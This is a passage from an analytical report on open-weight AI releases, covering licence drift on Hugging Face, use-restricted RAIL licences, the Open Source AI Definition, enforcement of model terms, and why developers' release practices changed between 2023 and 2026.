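| Datasets on Hugging Face | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models on Hugging Face | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications on GitHub | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

The licence text was missing from 95.8 per cent of the models. Well-known organisations did no better than hobbyists. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face, only seven included both the licence text and a copyright notice. When a model had both, applications using it kept the notice in fewer than 6 per cent of cases.

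The team warned that people who rely on a licence label alone may lack clear legal permission, though they noted that they are not lawyers. A company that labels its own model "MIT" would probably struggle to persuade a court that it had not meant to let people use the model. The risk is greater when whoever chose the label did not own the model.

### Belief, carelessness and the upload page

Laufer and colleagues suggested that developers relax licences because pressure towards openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Some uploaders may believe that nobody should restrict a model, much as Eric Hartford believed that his computer should do what he wanted. Others may have copied a template or never read the original licence. The derivative has the wrong label in either case, so readers can't tell from it why the licence changed.

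Uploaders left out the text of the MIT licence nearly every time, even though it restricts almost nothing. This suggests that licences are often lost through carelessness, since someone who objects to use restrictions has a reason to drop Gemma's licence but no comparable reason to leave out MIT's.

Habit probably explains much of the pattern in applications too. Jewitt and colleagues found that 81.5 per cent of projects built on closed models, which programmers reach through a company's paid service, also had permissive licences. Programmers seem to choose MIT or Apache for their own code whatever model it uses. The team also calculated that changing the application's licence would fix 86.4 per cent of the conflicts between models and applications. Most of these developers could have complied without giving up the model, so the conflicts look more like mistakes than deliberate protests.

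The design of the two websites also matters. On GitHub, programmers customarily put the licence in its own file, but on Hugging Face they usually name it at the top of the model card. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 3 per cent of the licence information they located on Hugging Face was in a separate file. Hugging Face's policy calls for such a file, but the site does not enforce this and accepts a one-word label. According to The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models*, the company joined BigScience and the RAIL Initiative in promoting use restrictions. The lack of enforcement fits poorly with that effort, because licences with such restrictions depend on people passing on the terms.

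In a talk published in Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025), Gabriel Toscano of Duke University reported that nearly 60 per cent of the models he found labelled "open" had no licence. He could not tell whether their makers had forgotten it or left it out on purpose. He proposed that sites require people to choose a licence when they upload a model. That would leave fewer models without a licence but would not stop people from choosing the wrong one. Hugging Face could also warn uploaders when their choice conflicts with the licence of the declared parent model. If most of the wrong labels then disappeared, carelessness would be the better explanation. If uploaders ignored the warning, it would seem more likely that they believed their labels were right.

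### Shorter and more automatic model cards

Model cards also lose information as people modify models. Laufer and colleagues found that 67 per cent of the models on Hugging Face had a card, with a median length of 238 words. Models with a known parent or derivative almost always had one, but a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its derivative's. About 30 per cent of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". These phrases appeared in the cards of fine-tuned models but not merged or compressed ones, so fine-tuning software probably writes them.

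If someone compresses a model without retraining it, a short card that links to the original card and explains the compression may be enough. Fine-tuning is different because it can change how a model behaves and even remove its refusals. Meta's safety results for Llama 2-Chat do not apply to a version trained to answer everything, and a card generated from a template cannot include new results unless someone has tested that version. The person who publishes it needs to warn people about the change, as Hartford did.

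Even the information that outsiders need for basic research is scarce. Choksi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which only 18 per cent of models documented possible biases and 14 per cent declared their training data. In the 2026 licence audit, 7.1 per cent of 1.9 million models listed a training dataset in the field provided. Open weights let more people modify models, and poor records make it harder for them to understand the models they start from.

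### A smaller share of a much larger total

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, found that RAIL licences, which restrict how a model may be used, had spread quickly on Hugging Face after the release of BLOOM and Stable Diffusion. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, which shares several authors with that study, reported that 12.1 per cent of models had RAIL licences in 2025 and 61.5 per cent had open source licences.

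| Date | Models with any licence | Models under RAIL licences | RAIL share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | About 20,000 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | About 40,000 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 174,163 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| 2025 | Almost 650,000 | About 79,000 | 12.1% |

These shares are comparable only if they are percentages of the same thing. The earlier study counted models with a licence. The 2025 paper covers 1.7 million models, almost 650,000 of them licensed, and does not specify which total it used for its percentages. They must also be percentages of licensed models, because 61.5 per cent of all 1.7 million would be more than a million models with open source licences, far more than the number with any licence.

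The RAIL share fell by about half in just over a year, even though the number of RAIL models nearly doubled. The 2025 paper is right that adoption was still increasing, but other licences were spreading much faster.

The 12.1 per cent figure probably leaves out the Llama and Gemma licences, which also restrict use. It implies 79,000 models, close to the 77,022 with OpenRAIL labels that the reading group AI-MAT-RG counted in June 2025. Jewitt and colleagues used a broader category and found machine-learning licences on 19.0 per cent of licensed models in April 2025. Adding Llama 2 to the RAIL models of January 2024 gives 26 per cent, so the share appears to have fallen by this measure too, though less steeply. The comparison is rough because the two teams sorted licences differently.

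The RAIL share could fall without thousands of developers changing their minds about restrictions, because most derivatives keep the parent's licence. The terms of one popular base model can therefore spread to thousands of others. More than a third of the OpenRAIL labels in the June count were for the licence written for Stable Diffusion. As people turned to base models under Apache or MIT, including DeepSeek's after it dropped its use restrictions, the RAIL share would have fallen even if every uploader had copied the parent's licence.

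### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To qualify, a system must let anyone use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. The developer must provide the weights, the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition allows a licence to require that modified versions keep the same terms. RAIL licences carry their terms over to modified versions too, but they fail the definition because they forbid certain uses.

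When it criticised Llama 2, the Open Source Initiative objected to use restrictions because a developer cannot know in advance which uses will turn out to be good. It argued that Linux ended up in medical devices and aircraft because nobody had limited its uses. Even a rule to obey the law causes trouble, since laws differ between countries and some are unjust. DeepSeek's earlier licence, for example, relied on Chinese law. Writing for All Things Open, supporters of the definition called their goal "permissionless innovation".

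The designers of RAIL licences worried instead about developers without lawyers. McDuff and colleagues wrote that these developers often had to choose "between openness and democratization on one hand, and responsible use on the other". They could publish a model with no restrictions or keep it private. A use-restricted licence offered a compromise. An essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute likewise described having had almost no alternative to closing access.

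McDuff and colleagues also argued that legislation moves too slowly and that developers know their own models' weaknesses. A translation program that makes many mistakes, for example, may be fine for a holiday but dangerous for medical documents. This is a good reason to give users a specific warning, but a weaker one for the standard lists of forbidden uses, which cover things like harassment and fraud and vary little between models. The designers later built an online tool that lets developers add clauses to a basic list, and about half of the people who made the 308 licences in their study added some.

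Part of the dispute is about what to call models with use restrictions. In the webinar described in the Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, some argued for "responsible source" instead of "open source". A guest writer in the Open Source Initiative's *On the emerging landscape of open AI* thought the more important question was whether definitions of open licensing should change to include responsible licensing as "a flavor of open", but did not answer it. A new name would clear up some confusion but would not settle whether the user should decide how to use a model, as the Open Source Initiative holds, or the developer should, as under a RAIL licence.

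The Open Source Initiative's definition also excludes many models that have no use restrictions. Choksi and colleagues distinguish "use openness", the freedom to use a model as one likes, from "process openness", which means having what is needed to reproduce it. OpenAI released its speech model Whisper under an Apache licence but did not publish the training data. BLOOM has a well-documented training process and a list of forbidden uses, so it does more than Whisper to democratize development but less to democratize use. The Software Freedom Conservancy, which defends free software, complained that the definition was too lax because the Initiative had weakened its requirements so that some existing systems could pass.

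### Whether anyone enforces the rules

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that people regularly violated AI developers' terms. Some companies had suspended users' accounts, but no developer had sued for damages or an injunction. Suspending an account does not stop someone from running a model on their own computer.

Developers might well lose a case over a breach of a model licence. Software licences rely largely on copyright, and courts have upheld the conditions of open source code licences. In 2024 a French appeal court awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange for breaking one. But Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright mostly does not cover model weights, because training produces them automatically, so there may be nothing to license. The Open Source AI Definition leaves the question open,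 noting that weights might be "free by their nature". When Meta used copyright notices against copies of LLaMA in 2023, GitHub removed the projects, and no court decided whether Meta was right. Meta was also trying to stop people from sharing the model, rather than from misusing it.

A developer could rely on contract law instead, but a contract generally binds only those who agree to it. The company that built its app on the mislabelled Gemma derivative may never have seen Google's terms. Licence drift therefore makes enforcement harder as well as less likely.

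Violations are also hard to detect. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* notes that software can find a restricted model in a public project but usually cannot detect what people do with it. Hidden marks in a model's weights or output might help trace a copy whose label has changed. The paper also suggests that the public could report violations, as they sometimes do with open source software. That requires people to keep watching, and few do on Hugging Face, where Choksi and colleagues found that activity on a model's discussion page lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people.

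The clauses may still do some good without lawsuits. A company's lawyers may advise it to follow terms that no court has tested, and a hosting site can cite a licence when it removes a model. But these effects depend on the licence staying attached to copies of the model, and they are weakest against anonymous users who never intended to comply.

Henderson and Lemley think it is often better that developers cannot enforce such terms, because the terms can discourage honest research and protect companies from competition. They acknowledge that this leaves developers with fewer ways to prevent misuse. They would rather legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid, and they warn against relying on private licences. California relied on them when its AI Transparency Act required certain terms to accompany models. A statute would give the public some say over the rules, which neither a RAIL licence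 nor the Open Source AI Definition does. It would also apply to someone who misused the Gemma derivative, whether its page listed the licence as "Gemma", as "MIT" or not at all.

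## Did the rhetoric change the norms?

Eight releases since 2023 differ far more in their terms and precautions than in what their developers promised.

| Release | Claim | Licence | Safety tuning | Staging | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (February 2023) | "Democratizing access" for researchers | Research only | None | Approval case by case, until the leak | Measurements of bias, little on misuse |
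| Llama 2 (July 2023) | "Democratizing access", wider economic benefits | Meta's own, with forbidden uses and a limit on very large companies | Extensive in the chat models | One size held back, the rest public at once | Detailed safety results |
| Mistral 7B (September 2023) | An alternative to an "oligopoly" | Apache 2.0 | None | None | No safety tests at release |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | "Clear open access" | MIT | Some | None | Safety report months later |
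| gpt-oss (August 2025) | "Democratizing access", "democratic AI" | Apache 2.0 with a usage policy | Extensive | Two postponements, no trial period | Model card and a study of worst-case misuse |
| Inkling (July 2026) | AI development "in many hands" | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Early access for four testing organisations | Short model card, fuller account two weeks later |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | An "open shield" | Close to MIT, with a clause for the largest companies | Yes, but easy to overcome | Selected partners first, weights about two weeks later | A public ledger of software flaws |
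| Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | Power to "own, customize, and control" AI | Modified MIT, with limits on hosting companies | Yes | Hosted preview of about three weeks | Refusal rates on public tests |

Nearly all these developers promised to widen access to AI or weaken a few companies' hold on it, so those promises cannot explain why their precautions varied so much. But developers argued for openness in different ways, and their circumstances changed as weights leaked, companies gained products to protect, and Chinese models caught up. Four explanations are worth testing.

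- Talk of democratization persuaded developers. If so, terms should loosen where developers take the language most seriously, sometimes at a cost to themselves.
- Companies used the language to justify choices that suited their business. Similar words should then accompany different terms, and the terms should follow what each company sells.
- Leaks and easy modification made restrictions pointless. Developers should then drop the restrictions that failed and keep those that still work.
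- Competition between companies and countries forced developers to open up. Terms should then change soon after a rival's release.

### The same words with different terms

Meta wrote of democratizing access both when it vetted every LLaMA user and five months later, when it let almost anyone download Llama 2. Since the language stayed the same, something else must account for the change in terms. Mistral likewise promised developers control over their models in both 2023 and 2026, but the later model came with built-in refusals and a stricter licence.

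Z.ai changed course even faster. In June 2026 its founder, Jie Tang, announced GLM-5.2 under the heading "Frontier Intelligence Belongs to Everyone", according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026). SemiAnalysis noted that the model's weights came under the MIT licence. Two months later Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 and added a licence clause for very large companies. It explained this more cautious release in the language of openness, saying that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and also needs an "open shield", according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

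DeepSeek is the closest example of a developer acting on principle. R1's MIT licence allowed competitors to undercut DeepSeek's own paid service. But its founder, Liang Wenfeng, described a principle that had more to do with scientific recognition than with democracy.

Persuasion is a better explanation for some hobbyists, such as Eric Hartford, who removed refusals from models on principle. Many people have since uploaded similar models, and their reasons are mostly unknown.

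Events also shaped the language. After R1, national competition led OpenAI to use "democratic" in a new sense, to describe AI from democratic countries.

### How newspapers framed the debate

Newspapers carry arguments about openness to people outside the industry. Paris, Guo and Moon, in *One of Silicon Valley's Most Divisive Topics*, analysed 223 articles published between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 104 came from four American newspapers, 65 from the French newspaper Le Monde and 54 from the English-language China Daily. The team searched for phrases such as "open source AI" and kept articles with at least one sentence about openness in AI. One researcher then read them all and grouped their arguments by theme.

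Only 16 of the articles appeared before June 2023, when LLaMA had already leaked and Llama 2 was weeks from release. Newspaper coverage is therefore unlikely to have persuaded Meta to loosen its terms. Another 79 articles appeared after R1's release in January 2025. Most coverage came after the releases, although it may have influenced later ones.

All the newspapers except China Daily described an explicit dispute between open and closed AI, and few articles mentioned degrees of openness or distinguished between kinds of model. Paris and colleagues found that this framing often came from the executives, researchers and officials whom journalists quoted, very few of whom expressed a nuanced view. Coverage could also portray a company that published both open and closed models as not fully sincere about openness. By 2026 Meta, Mistral and OpenAI had all published both.

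The vocabulary obscured the middle ground between open and closed models. Of 156 articles in English, 146 used the term "open source" and only four used "open weights". The articles contained 92 definitions of openness, of which 35 referred to source code and six to weights. Two articles called the first LLaMA open source despite Meta's restrictions.

About two thirds of the articles mentioned a benefit to society, and a third mentioned a risk. Democratization and inclusiveness came up in 41 articles and misuse in 44. A quarter of the articles mentioned what companies stood to gain.

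The study shows that an either-or debate had spread across American and French newspapers, but not whether that framing became more common over time or changed anyone's opinion. China Daily, also in the sample, is not independent of the state, so its lack of debate is weak evidence of what Chinese researchers and officials argue among themselves. Still, a reader who knows only "open" and "closed" has little reason to ask whether a company could let defenders use a model first and publish the weights later.

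### Why companies give AI software away

The best direct evidence about companies' motives concerns software rather than models. Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, studied 43 AI software projects that companies and other organisations had donated to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open source projects. The projects were already open source, but by donating them, companies gave up sole control and let a wider group govern them. Model releases rarely democratize governance in this way.

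Osborne compared what donors said before and after donating, using 40 of their earlier pitches and 37 later blog posts. He also sent a questionnaire to the projects' maintainers, received answers about 16 of the projects, and interviewed ten maintainers and two foundation employees.

| Reason for donating | Respondents who called it important |
|---|---|
| Attract new contributors | 100% |
| Increase adoption | 88% |
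| Adopt open governance | 81% |
| Improve the company's reputation | 75% |
| Speed up development | 69% |
| Influence industry standards | 63% |

Companies mostly valued shared governance for what it would bring them. Developers at rival companies hesitate to improve software that a competitor controls, and a neutral foundation removes that obstacle. One maintainer expected "a community helping us achieve our own goals". But several maintainers also wanted to give back to the open source projects they relied on, and 38 per cent of respondents said developers, rather than managers, had driven the decision to donate.

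The hoped-for help did not always arrive. Osborne cites a study of PyTorch, a widely used tool for building AI that Meta donated in 2022. Chip makers contributed more after the donation, but Meta contributed less, and overall activity did not increase.

These findings may not carry over to model releases. There were only sixteen answers, none came from PyTorch's maintainers, and people may overstate respectable motives. Osborne also worked for the Linux Foundation as a research contractor, though he took steps to limit how this affected his results. Most importantly, companies had not handed any models to a foundation when he wrote. A company that publishes weights gives up control over each copy but keeps control over the next version. Osborne thought that reputation, adoption, outside contributions and influence over standards probably motivated model releases too, but that shared governance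 did not.

Meta's public statements support him. When Llama 2 came out, Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, wrote that "openness isn't altruism" and that Meta believed openness was in its interest. Zuckerberg said much the same about Llama 3. Meta's executives described both democratization and the company's commercial motives, so it would be unfair to say that Meta used the first to hide the second.

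Meta and Mistral also withheld more once they had paid services to protect. The label "open" can have legal value too. Paris and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act exempts some systems with open source licences and requires less documentation from developers of open general-purpose models.

DeepSeek's use of the MIT licence is the main difficulty for the commercial explanation. Recruitment, reputation and more users could all have made the licence worthwhile, but if every possible advantage counts as commercial, the explanation can fit almost any decision.

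### What the LLaMA leak changed

Meta stopped approving LLaMA users individually a few months after the model's weights leaked, which is consistent with the idea that the leak made vetting pointless. But the number of requests would have made vetting hard to continue anyway. Meta also learned from the leak how much outsiders could do with the model, so the leak may have influenced Meta partly for commercial reasons.

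Leaks may help explain which restrictions Meta kept. It stopped choosing individual users but required the largest companies to ask for permission. Choosing users is nearly useless against someone who has a leaked copy. A leak weakens the permission requirement much less, because a company with 700 million users is easy to identify and has lawyers who worry about being sued. Meta's list of forbidden uses fits this explanation less well, since it was about as hard to enforce as the old rules. A company may still want such a list to protect its reputation or to show regulators that it tried.

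The leak cannot explain why Llama 2 and Mistral 7B differed, because both appeared after it. Both developers knew that people would copy and modify the weights, but Meta spent months on safety tuning and Mistral did none. A leak also cannot explain DeepSeek's new licence, because DeepSeek's earlier weights were already public. The difficulty of enforcing its old rules might have mattered, but they were just as hard to enforce when DeepSeek wrote them.

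### Pressure from rivals and governments

Competition best explains why OpenAI released gpt-oss. Within two weeks of DeepSeek's release of R1, Sam Altman called for a different open source strategy, and gpt-oss followed six months later.

Competition from other open models left OpenAI free to set its own precautions. It released gpt-oss under the same permissive licence that Mistral had used in 2023, but tested it for misuse more thoroughly than Meta had tested Llama 2. DeepSeek had also used a permissive licence, but published far less safety information at release. Licensing and safety practice varied independently, which is hard to explain if one belief in openness caused both. OpenAI already had rules for dangerous capabilities in its closed models, and it applied them to gpt-oss.

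Falling behind does not always make a company more open. After Llama lost developers to Chinese models, Meta published some new models but kept its strongest ones private. Competition gives companies a reason to publish something, but what they hold back depends partly on their business.

Governments have both encouraged open models and considered restricting them. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) observes that governments increasingly treat openness as a strategic priority, and cites the White House's 2025 action plan. A year after that plan, US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts saw a possible change in Chinese regulation as models such as GLM-5.2 approached the frontier. A government that wants influence abroad has a reason to encourage open models, but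 those models may also help its enemies.

### The best explanation for each practice

Commercial interest is consistent with how most companies handled safety tuning. Customers want a model that behaves predictably, and ChatGPT had led both users and politicians to expect refusals. Mistral skipped safety tuning when it was a new company in a hurry, but three years later it advertised safety tuning to businesses. The larger companies did more safety tuning over time, which is evidence against the idea that easy modification made developers give up on it. Persuasion matters most in explaining why hobbyists removed safety tuning, although they usually talked about autonomy rather than democratization.

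Competition and commercial interest together shape licensing. Permissive terms help a developer win users from its rivals, and DeepSeek, OpenAI and Thinking Machines all chose them. The restrictions that returned in 2026, in the licences for Kimi K3, Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4, limited other companies' business. Developers were more willing to drop rules against harmful use than rules that protected their income. The rules against harmful use were also hard to enforce, which probably made them easier to drop.

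This change began before R1 appeared in 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of the most popular models on Hugging Face. Models with an acceptable-use policy fell from 14.5 per cent of the sample's downloads in 2023 to 9.7 per cent in 2024, and the share was the same in 2025. Over the same period, more downloads were of models whose developers asked people to accept conditions or share information first, so access did not simply become freer.

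For staged release, leaks best explain why developers stopped relying on vetted downloads. But none of the four explanations accounts for why several developers began to delay weights again in 2025 and 2026. They did so because the models had become more dangerous. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai delayed the weights because the training had worked so well.

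Commercial interest may still be a factor, because a company can sell hosted access before releasing the weights. OpenAI's second postponement of gpt-oss is better evidence of caution, because the company had no paid gpt-oss service to promote in the meantime. The delay did, however, briefly spare its other products some competition.

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, argued for staged release in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which sorts models into three zones. Under the framework, developers may publish the weights of a green model, should stage or restrict the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. It treats an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

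The same document lists the "diffusion of power" among the benefits of open weights and evidently treats that aim as compatible with a cautious release. As an example, it says that Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 only after finishing its safety evaluations. This makes the release sound more cautious than it was, since Z.ai had announced the timetable before it finished testing. Written rules from a leading open developer are still a step towards a norm, because others can now criticise Z.ai for breaking them.

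### Whether open models spread power

Even if talk of democratization did not cause these changes, it may affect who benefits from them. David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Open (for business)* (2023) that openness can strengthen the companies it is supposed to weaken. Large companies present open AI as an alternative to concentrated power. Outsiders then build on the free models and tools, learn to work with them, and find bugs or make improvements that the companies can use. The companies' technology becomes the standard, and they keep the processors, data and money needed to build the next model. Openness may not bring the promised outside scrutiny either, since few independent auditors can afford to study a very large model.

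Zuckerberg's case for Llama and Luke Sernau's memo at Google both support much of this argument.

The best reply is that the companies did not stay dominant. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* argues that, in principle, broader access can help universities, small firms and civil society depend less on a few providers. Longpre and colleagues supply figures from an analysis of 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. They calculated market shares using only downloads from each model's first year, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses.

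Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40 and 60 per cent of downloads before late 2022, but only a marginal share by 2025. In the sample of popular models, the share of all companies fell from 69 to 37 per cent, while the share of unaffiliated individuals rose from 17 to 39 per cent. The three companies' share also fell when the team credited each adapted model to the developer of the original, so individuals adapting large companies' models does not fully explain the decline.

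This is good evidence against lasting dependence on one company's models, because developers who had built on Llama moved to Qwen when it suited them better. It is weaker evidence that power has spread throughout the industry. Downloads do not measure use, four of the nine authors work for Hugging Face, and the paper cites an estimate that closed models account for 80 per cent of AI use and 95 per cent of revenue. Concentration among open models also began to rise again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen accounted for 14 per cent of recent downloads, so one group of large companies may be replacing another.

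Widder, West and Whittaker's argument is therefore stronger about the resources needed to build models than about dependence on any one supplier. An open model makes it easier to leave a supplier, but someone still has to pay to build the next model.

### Weights that few people can run

Publishing a model also does less for ordinary users than the language of democratization suggests. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability, whether someone can obtain a model, from access, whether they can use it. Access depends on whether they have enough computing power and money, whether they have the skill or software to operate the model, and whether it is useful to them, for example by working in their language.

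Even in a compressed form, the largest version of Llama 3.1 needs at least eight data-centre processors to run. These cost about $200,000 in early 2025, and eight processors suitable for DeepSeek-V3 cost about $256,000. Servers, electricity and maintenance cost extra. DeepSeek charged $1.10 per million output tokens for V3 on its own service, so $256,000 would have bought about 230 billion tokens.

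Renting processors is cheaper than buying them, and many smaller models run on a home computer. But the models most users download have not grown as fast as the ones developers release. Longpre and colleagues found that the average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A few well-equipped users account for most of the increase in the average.

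For most people, a cheap hosted service democratizes use more than a large set of weights does. The independence that weights offer mainly benefits people who have the hardware to run them. The cost of that hardware also keeps some criminals from running the largest models. Solaiman and colleagues point out that an easy interface helps harmful users too.

Open models can be hard to adapt for reasons other than hardware. Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, imagine an organisation that publishes a model for a minority dialect, along with its code and training data, so that the dialect's speakers can adapt the model. The speakers might lack the money to do so, or not know that "open source" means they may change the model. If they do adapt it, they might still depend on the organisation to keep it working. The organisation cannot tell from the licence whether it has given the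 community more independence, so it would have to ask the speakers.

### Missing evidence

Most of this reasoning relies on what developers announced and when, and the records that would settle the question are mostly private. Solaiman and colleagues note that developers rarely, if ever, share how they reach release decisions. Minutes or emails from DeepSeek might show whether anyone defended the 11 forbidden uses before R1, and which arguments prevailed. Meta's drafts of the Llama 2 licence might show whether the leak came up. Research on company language has the same limitation. In *Openness Hype and Open Washing*, for example, Greve (2024) examined how Meta, IBM and OpenAI used the idea of openness in documents written for the public.

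Surveying the same developers every year would also help. Researchers could ask whether they expect safety tests before a release, which licence they would choose, and why. If the answers changed after R1 but not after a widely read essay about democratization, competition would be a more likely cause than persuasion. Researchers also need to study users, since Lee and colleagues found little research into why people choose open models.

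Unreleased models are the hardest to study. A company may have kept one private because it was dangerous or too weak to be worth publishing, and outsiders usually never learn that it existed. A comparison of public releases will therefore miss some of the cases in which a company withheld a model out of caution.
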